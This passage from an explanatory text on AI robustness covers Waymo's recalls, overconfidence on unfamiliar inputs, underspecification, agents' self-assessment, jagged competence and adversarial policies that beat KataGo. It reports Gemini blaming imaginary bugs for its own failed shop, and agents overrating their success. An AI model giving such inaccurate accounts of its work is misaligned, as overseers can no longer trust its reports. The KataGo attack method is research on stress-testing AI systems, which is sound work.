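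This improvement depends on errors being reversible. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, even an expert can't limit the damage, and the total damage can again grow with the square of the number of steps. DAgger also has to let an unfinished policy take control and make mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that DAgger beat earlier methods in a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where mistakes were harmless. On a public road, someone would have to supervise every drive.

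### Randomizing the simulator

A policy that learns by reinforcement in a simulator already practises on its own mistakes, but only under the simulator's physics. Domain randomization addresses this by changing the physics from one practice run to the next. For the robot arm, the simulator might pick a random friction coefficient between 0.1 and 0.5 and also vary the box's mass, the camera noise and the delay. No single push then works every time, so the policy does best if it watches how the box responds and adjusts. Being able to do this gives it a better chance on a real table whose friction nobody has measured.

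In a well-known early success at OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained models only in simulation and then used them to solve a Rubik's Cube with a real five-fingered hand. As *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes, one model estimated the state of the cube from camera images, and a control policy moved the fingers. The team used automatic domain randomization, in which a program generates simulated environments of steadily increasing difficulty, instead of choosing the ranges of random variation by hand.

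Some of the control policies had a memory of earlier events in the same attempt. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that these policies were learning during the test itself, even though their network weights were fixed. An arm pushing boxes could do something similar by first nudging each box gently, measuring how far it slides and adjusting the next push accordingly.

The experiment showed that a policy could transfer a very difficult skill from simulation to hardware. It is weaker evidence that randomization alone closes the gap between the two, because Akkaya and colleagues credit the result to automatic randomization combined with a robot platform built for machine learning. Randomization also varies only what the simulator can represent. If the simulator does not model spilled water, training with a wider range of friction coefficients may help a little on a wet table, but the policy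 will never have practised with a box that begins to float or a camera lens covered in droplets.

The gap was still a research problem six years later. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), which surveys its causes, remedies and measurement, describes it as very complex and sets out directions for future work. Robot developers accept the gap because simulation is much cheaper than practice on hardware.

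### Waymo and the school buses

Controllers that have driven long distances on real roads also have trouble in unfamiliar situations. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its driving system had covered more than 100 million miles by July 2025. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to describe safety defects in writing, so there is a detailed public record of the system's failures.

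American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and stay stopped while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car, with nobody in it to intervene, drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached the bus's right side from a side street and at first stopped. It then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away along its left side. On the way, it passed close to students who were getting off.

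Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that keep cars from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

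One part of the car's software had begun sending another part predictions that it had not sent before. The buses were behaving as they always had, so this was not the usual kind of distribution shift. The two parts could fail in combination even if neither was new or badly built.

The car's goal may have been intact. Waymo wanted its cars to wait for school buses and also to keep out of the way of buses. The false prediction brought these aims into conflict, and the car acted on the wrong one. So far, this resembles MCAS acting on a false sensor reading.

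The repair complicates that reading. According to the NHTSA notice, the updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo therefore changed the software's priorities, which is more like correcting the reward model of Ngo and colleagues' planner than its transition model. The old priorities were wrong even when the software's predictions were accurate, because a car that really is blocking a school bus should still wait while children cross. They had done little visible harm only because the software seldom predicted a conflict.

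So the bad prediction exposed an existing error about priorities. The failure still looks more like an honest mistake than the pursuit of a wrong goal, because Waymo wanted the car to have both aims and the car's behavior was meant to be considerate to the bus. Christiano's well-meaning assistant could make the same kind of error.

### What the repair achieved

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October 2025, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

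These failures were rare enough to be hard to find in testing. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles, with about one citation for every 1.5 million miles. The true rate of violations was surely higher, because many would have gone without a ticket. Even so, a company could drive a new release for several hundred thousand miles and see nothing wrong.

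In November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, notes that the district had documented 19 violations and asks whether the company would comply. Waymo refused. It believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

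Cars continued to pass school buses, but at least one later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars that need help: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

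The software handled the first part of this encounter well by stopping and asking for help, but the human check meant to catch its errors failed. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) presents human error as the established cause, but the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further case in Austin on 25 March, when a bus was stopped for students.

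In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

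NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued after the update, but the update could still have reduced their rate. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update included most of a school year. If there were 10 violations in those first two months and 15 in the next seven, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 2. A real comparison would also have to account for changes in the number of cars and the distance they drove. If several of the later violations resembled the one on 12 January, better driving software would have prevented only some of them.

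### Flooded roads and closed lanes

The same fleet had trouble with two other hazards in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as a general defect on faster roads. The car had recognised the hazard, so the weakness was in how it responded. Waymo had no permanent repair ready and temporarily restricted driving in places and weather where such floods were likely.

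NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said that its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company suspended or restricted freeway driving, changed the software to correct both problems, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

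The problem came back within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None led to a collision or an injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

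Such failures are hard to fix one at a time because construction crews and police officers can close a road in endless ways. An update that teaches cars to recognise the layouts behind the June recall may do little to help them handle a line of police cars moving slowly across every lane. Waymo's most dependable remedy so far has been to keep its cars away from situations they handle badly, but it can do this only once it knows what those situations are.

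None of this had consequences on the scale of the two 737 MAX crashes. The most serious event in the Waymo investigations occurred in January 2026, when a car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports that the child had minor injuries. Investigators have not linked the collision to the defects in the recalls. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a fleet with that record could still fail repeatedly at a few tasks.

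Several things kept the harm local. A car can hit only what is near it, and an error by one car did not cause errors elsewhere. Waymo said the systems that detect and avoid pedestrians were still working during the school bus incidents. The company could also update every car within two weeks or order them all off the freeway. But the cars share their software, so they share its weaknesses. Seven of them drove into closed lanes on the same day in May, and any other car in the fleet could have made the same mistake in their place.

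## Confident errors in unfamiliar situations

A system that could detect when a situation was unfamiliar could stop or ask for help before it did damage. Waymo would then not have to find every gap in its cars' training by watching them fail. Many neural networks already assign each answer a probability of being right, called confidence, and low confidence might serve as a warning. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct.

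Engineers can measure calibration only on cases they have data for. A network that is well calibrated on those cases may still make very confident predictions on inputs it has no evidence about.

### Certainty far from the training data

Suppose a network sorts leaves from two plant species by their length. It calculates a score for each species, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the long-leaved species scores higher by a, the network's confidence in that species is

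confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

All the training leaves were between 3 and 7 centimetres long, and the network has learned the rule a = length − 5 from them.

| Leaf length | Score gap a | Confidence in the long-leaved species |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 cm | 5 | 0.993 |
| 15 cm | 10 | 0.99995 |

Only the 6-centimetre leaf resembles anything in the training data. The 15-centimetre leaf may well come from a third species, yet the network classifies it with more confidence than any leaf it trained on, because it is only extending a straight line fitted to the training data.

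In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network does this in general. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region each class's score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, where the scores follow straight lines. Unless two of the lines have the same slope, the gap between them keeps growing, and the confidence in the top class approaches 1. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, simple ReLU networks settle into these straight lines quickly.

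Scaling down the scores, a common way to correct overconfidence, does not solve this. If engineers divide every score in the leaf network by 10, its confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at 105 centimetres instead of 15.

Radial basis function networks, for example, don't have this problem. Each unit responds to how close the input is to a stored example. Far from all the examples, every unit outputs almost nothing, so the network spreads its confidence evenly over the classes. Hein and colleagues considered getting a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks a very important open problem.

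Their theorem requires inputs that can grow forever, but pixel values are capped. It also doesn't cover the transformer networks behind today's language models, whose scores are not piecewise linear. Still, Hein and colleagues showed that the same trick usually works for images. They took random noise, multiplied it until an image classifier was 99.9 percent confident, and then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. On each of four standard image collections, an ordinarily trained classifier was still more than 95 percent confident about at least 98.7 percent of the resulting images.

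### Drift towards a default answer

Someone had to construct those inputs, and unfamiliar inputs that arise without such effort often have a milder effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs and reviews by new customers. The less an input resembled the training data, the closer the network's output usually came to a constant, which was close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that prediction assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

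Kang and colleagues trace the drift to how a signal passes through the network. Training tunes each layer to respond strongly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The final output then depends mostly on the numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input, which together produce roughly the constant answer.

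Developers can train a network to abstain more often as its inputs become less familiar. Kang and colleagues set up a task with ten classes of image, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so a system that ignores the image does best by abstaining. They trained one network to predict the points for each option. As they added noise to the images, its predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and it abstained more and more. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, never abstained.

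Whether confidence rises or falls seems to depend on how strongly the new input triggers patterns the network has learned. Noise and blur usually trigger them more weakly. But Kang and colleagues found that images altered to fool a classifier produced stronger internal signals than normal images, and the classifier's output moved away from its default. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and asked a network to estimate ages. Its estimates rose with the noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

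Even when a model becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs, it may remain far too confident. Hein and colleagues tested a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95 percent on new photographs of the same kinds and 80 percent on photographs of house numbers, where none of its answers could be right.

The default answer isn't always safe, either. Suppose a network predicts from sensor readings whether a power line is sound, and 99 percent of the lines in its training data were sound. If its predictions drift towards the default on unfamiliar readings, it will be 99 percent confident that the line will hold. This is a sensible guess if worn lines are as rare as they were in training, but strange readings may be a sign that worn lines are more common. Kang and colleagues' classifier became cautious because they had penalized mistakes heavily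 and given it a way to abstain.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The training process that produced a model could have produced many others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses fresh examples of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other kinds of input, but the test gives developers no reason to prefer one over another.

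A simple model of an epidemic shows how this can happen. It has two unknowns: β, the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 when β = 0.3 and D = 10, and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both settings fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5 percent in the second. A program that fits the model to early data will produce one of these forecasts, or a different one, depending on its starting values.

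D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a standard network on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. On the usual test, the copies got 75.9 percent of images right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. At that spread, a copy two standard deviations above the average would get about 25 percent right, and a copy two below would get about 15 percent. Copies that did slightly better on the usual test were not reliably better on the pixelated images, so picking the top scorer would not have been a reliable way to get a copy that handled pixelation well.

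How much the copies differed depended on the test. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Underspecification explains only part of the failure on pixelated images, since every copy did badly on them and the average drop of 56 points was far larger than the differences between copies. A bigger network trained on many more images did much better on pixelated ones, at 55.5 percent, but its copies' scores still varied on some tests.

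Confidence can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the copies they compared had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic that had checked the system's confidence figures on its old cameras could not have known how reliable they would be on a new one.

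### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is a separate check that tries to flag inputs unlike the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a common method, which is to set a threshold on the classifier's confidence. Engineers might choose the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass. The detector flags any input that scores below the threshold, and the system can then abstain or call in a person.

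Hein and colleagues measured how many unfamiliar images get past such a threshold. They also tried two remedies. In the first, they added noise images to the training data and rewarded the network for spreading its confidence evenly across the classes for those images. In the second, they slightly altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trained on the altered images. The figures below are for the classifier of animals and vehicles.

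| Unfamiliar images | Missed after ordinary training | Missed after training on noise | Missed after training on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| House numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Photographs of other everyday things | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |

The remedies worked well on noise and on house numbers but did not help with photographs of other everyday objects. This is a serious weakness, because a system in use is more likely to encounter a new kind of object than noise. All these detectors are several years old, and better ones exist, but any detector has to distinguish new things from familiar ones that look similar.

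False alarms also limit detectors. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 88 percent of those, as the best one here did with house numbers. Because it also flags 5 percent of familiar inputs, it will raise about 570 false alarms for each unfamiliar input it catches. Engineers can make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but then it will miss more unfamiliar inputs.

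Another method is to train several copies of a network and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Pairs of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers disagreed on about 25 percent of ordinary test images and 51 percent of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal, but it misses many errors. Each copy was right on only about 26 percent of the unusual photographs, while two copies agreed on 49 percent. They must have agreed on the same wrong answer for at least 23 percent, and a detector that relies on disagreement would have missed all of those errors.

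Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would sometimes raise false alarms or miss failures. Kang and colleagues note that a network can handle a set of images well even though the set differs measurably from the training data, for example because it contains only one familiar type of image. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses did so because of a fault in a software update, so a check on their camera images would probably have found nothing odd.

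In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut points out that researchers have studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs widely in image classification but less in systems that act. An agent's situation includes its instructions, its tools and everything it has already done, and the combination can be new even when each part is ordinary.

### Whether agents know what they cannot do

Language-model agents can be asked whether they expect to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with three models from around the end of 2025. Each model attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

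| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Ranking score, estimate before the work | Ranking score, estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three models' estimates were far too high and barely separated good code from bad. Agents that saw only the task and the existing code did slightly better than those that also saw the solution, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer.

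They also asked for estimates while the work was under way. Claude's confidence fell in 97 percent of the tasks, but it fell about as much in tasks Claude went on to complete as in tasks it failed. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, and a simple statistical correction could do that better. But such a correction depends on the tasks staying the same. If engineers adjust the estimates to fit a success rate of 35 percent and the agent then moves to work where it succeeds 10 percent of the time, it may be overconfident again.

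Overconfidence matters because agents act on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn about 50 cents per contract offered, while one that accepted everything would roughly break even. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective after a few failures and made more money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time.

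With higher stakes, a smaller error in confidence is enough to do harm. If success gains 1 and failure loses 99, an agent should act only when its chance of success is above 99 percent. An agent that believes its chance is 99.5 percent will act, but if its true chance is 90 percent, the expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 99 = −9.

These experiments tested whether a model could predict its own failure at feasible tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes this from recognising that a task is infeasible, perhaps because the agent lacks a necessary tool or the instructions contradict each other. One might expect infeasibility to be easier to recognise, since the obstacle already exists and can be detected.

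Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created impossible tasks by removing tools that every successful run had used. They asked nine models to judge whether each task was possible before starting. GPT-5.5 did best, wrongly going ahead with 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B went ahead with 73.9 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model but went ahead with 54.6 percent of the impossible ones. Human checkers confirmed that over 94 percent of a sample of the impossible tasks could not be done, so mislabeled tasks explain little of these error rates. A low rate is not enough to show good judgment, because an agent that refused every task would score zero.

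*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closed that loophole with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version of it with a single obstacle, which the agent should decline or query. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random between the two scores at most 25 percent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at declining them, which suggests that making agents more capable will not by itself fix the problem.

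Some agents in Liu and colleagues' tests noticed the obstacle too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure, they cancelled first and then found that no suitable seat was available. They reported the problem honestly, but the traveller no longer had a flight.

Training may help agents better recognize their limits. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for stating a confidence that matches how the task turns out. In a text-based test environment, a small agent learned to identify earlier which tasks it would fail, and it completed as many tasks as before. It did not clearly get better at telling which attempts at the same task would fail, and results in an online shopping environment were inconclusive. Because the stated confidence is itself a learned output, it could lose its calibration when the tasks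 change, as with the retina classifiers and the new camera.

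## Jagged competence: what it is and how to measure it

An AI system has jagged competence if its strengths and weaknesses differ sharply from the usual human pattern. It may outdo specialists at one task and then fail at another that most people would find easier. Skills that we expect to go together in people are often unconnected in AI systems. For example, an electrician who can rewire a house usually also knows which jobs to turn down. But when Liu and colleagues tested agents on pairs of possible and impossible tasks, the agents' skill at completing the possible tasks was largely unrelated to their skill at declining the impossible ones.

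### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the idea back to 1988. That year, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning, which people find hard, and far more for perception, which people do effortlessly. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Morris and colleagues see similar unevenness in GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

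The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues, who found that AI could do some tasks but not others that people thought were equally hard. They called the boundary of what AI could do a "jagged frontier". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped popularise the idea under the name "jagged intelligence".

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives some examples. The best models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but they struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Google's Gemini ran a small online shop and then wrote a blog post about technical bugs that it said had held it back. Nearly all the bugs were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong places and did not realize that this was the problem.

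In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but that this inference fails for AI. For example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. All the models they tested did substantially worse when such details were added, although a child who can solve the original problem can usually solve this one too.

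### Weak skills and unfamiliar situations

Jaggedness describes how a system's skills compare with people's across many tasks, whether or not those tasks resemble its training. It differs from capability misgeneralization, which concerns how one policy performs before and after a distribution shift.

Jagged competence and capability misgeneralization can each occur without the other. Suppose the grid agent trained equally on forecasting demand and on scheduling repairs. It now forecasts better than any engineer but schedules repairs worse than a trainee, even for faults that came up thousands of times in its training. The agent is jagged without any distribution shift. Now suppose a heatwave unlike any on record makes both the agent's and the engineers' forecasts useless. The agent's forecasting has failed to generalize, but in a way people would recognise from their own experience.

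A small language model trained in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows both at once. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid of numbered tiles with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting boards and solved each one with a conventional algorithm. He then wrote each puzzle as a sequence of symbols, with the starting board first, then each move, and finally a full stop. The model learned to predict the next symbol from these sequences alone.

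On 3,000 new random boards, the model copied the algorithm's solution exactly 2,996 times, solved two more by another route, and failed on two. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability above 97 percent.

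This happens because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training puzzles would probably not include even one. Every training solution passed through nearly solved positions, but the training sequences never wrote those positions out as boards. The model had encountered them only as the result of a long list of moves, and it apparently could not use that experience when given the same position as a starting board.

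People master easy boards before hard ones, so a tester who saw the model solve hundreds of hard boards would probably not think to try an easy one. Adding short puzzles to the training data would probably fix this gap, but only after somebody noticed it.

### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. Evaluators choose a set of tasks and find out how well a group of people does on each. For task i, let x be the model's score, μ the human average and σ the standard deviation of the human scores. The model's standardised score, or z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which it beats or trails the human average. Evaluators then clip this score to a limit C, for example 3, so that one enormous superhuman result cannot dominate the calculation:

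z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σᵢ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

An index of 0 means the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task. Morris and colleagues call such a model smooth even if it does badly on all the tasks.

Two of Google's models and two tests illustrate the method. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition scored out of 15, on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2 percent with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

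| Model | Mathematics: score → z | Visual puzzles: score → z | Mean z | Index J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 → 1.99 | 41% → −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 → 2.29 | 75% → 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. The newer model does better on both tasks, but it improved more on the visual puzzles, so its index is about 0.6 lower. Morris and colleagues offer this as a worked example and do not endorse the two tests as a measure of either model.

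An index based on two tasks is very weak evidence, because the index depends heavily on which tasks evaluators include. Suppose they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro nine mathematics tests and one set of visual puzzles, and it got a z-score of 1.99 on each mathematics test and −1.02 on the puzzles. Its index would be 0.90, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro's in the table, although it would be just as weak at visual puzzles as before.

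The choice of people matters just as much. The mathematics baseline comes from students strong enough to enter the competition, whom Morris and colleagues describe as experts, while the visual baseline is for people in general. If ordinary adults averaged 0.5 on the mathematics test with a standard deviation of 1, both models would reach the limit of 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in the model.

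Tests with a maximum score cause a further problem. A model that got everything right on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore an index of 0.47. It would count as somewhat jagged despite making no mistakes on either test. The gap between its z-scores would reflect only how widely human scores vary and how far the human average is below the maximum on each test.

A longer and more principled list of tasks would help, but there is no obvious one. Morris and colleagues consider basing one on cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people use AI for. A standard theory of cognition gives a manageable 10 to 20 categories, but a high score for "memory" may not predict whether a model can do a particular job. Catalogues of practical skills are closer to real work, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 entries.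 What people use AI for changes from year to year, so an index based on it would always be somewhat out of date.

Even a good index would not show whether a system is safe. Morris and colleagues worry that a model with superhuman coding or science skills but little awareness of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. But they also suggest that gaps in ability can protect people, because a system that can't carry out every part of a complex plan still needs humans to do the rest. A falling index could therefore mean fewer accidents or a greater capacity to do harm on purpose, and evaluators would have to look at the individual skills to tell which.

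### Where the unevenness comes from

Toner suggests several reasons why AI is so much better at some tasks than at others of similar difficulty. One is that some results are much easier to check. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can run a program's tests or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one millions of times. Nobody can score a business strategy that quickly, because its results may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Even a plan for a child's summer camps is hard to score, because it involves prices, dates, reviews and the plans of the child's friends.

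Another reason is that models work from text, and some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. A programmer can give a model an entire codebase. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward computer systems, and some official guidance is out of date. The colleague also has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. A more capable model would not automatically have this knowledge, just as a better policy would not have given the grid agent the contents of a maintenance log it never received.

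The same skill can also be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another because some people try to make the model fail. A scientist who uses a model to analyse data wants it to succeed, but a model that answers messages from the public will encounter some people who don't, and a military model may face a well-resourced adversary. Toner grants that models have become harder to manipulate, but argues that some industries can tolerate the remaining weakness much better than others.

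Physical work is the clearest case, but Toner thinks office and research jobs involve more of it than people assume. An event planner works mostly at a computer but also walks around the venue. In chemistry, machines can already mix powders and liquids and measure the results. Other laboratories depend on people who build a part, find that it doesn't quite work and try to work out why. An experienced chemist might be able to help by video call, but only because they have spent decades handling such equipment.

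Of these causes, only the difficulty of checking results is mainly about training. The others depend on where people use a system, so its performance may look quite consistent in the developer's tests while customers find it very uneven.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, almost every time. This worked even though the board game seems to have only one of the problems above, adversaries. A computer can check who won, everything relevant is on the board, and nothing physical is at stake. Programs also improve by playing against themselves, so they get plenty of practice against an opponent playing to win.

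Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. It also searches through possible continuations before it moves, and each step of this search is called a visit. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

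They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary could not look inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to see how it would respond. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, so under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for that area. KataGo, playing without search, passed anyway and lost. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

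So they trained another one, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's own training. This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring from outside. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research group's website, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. The attack also worked on the original KataGo, without the ban on early passing:

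| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

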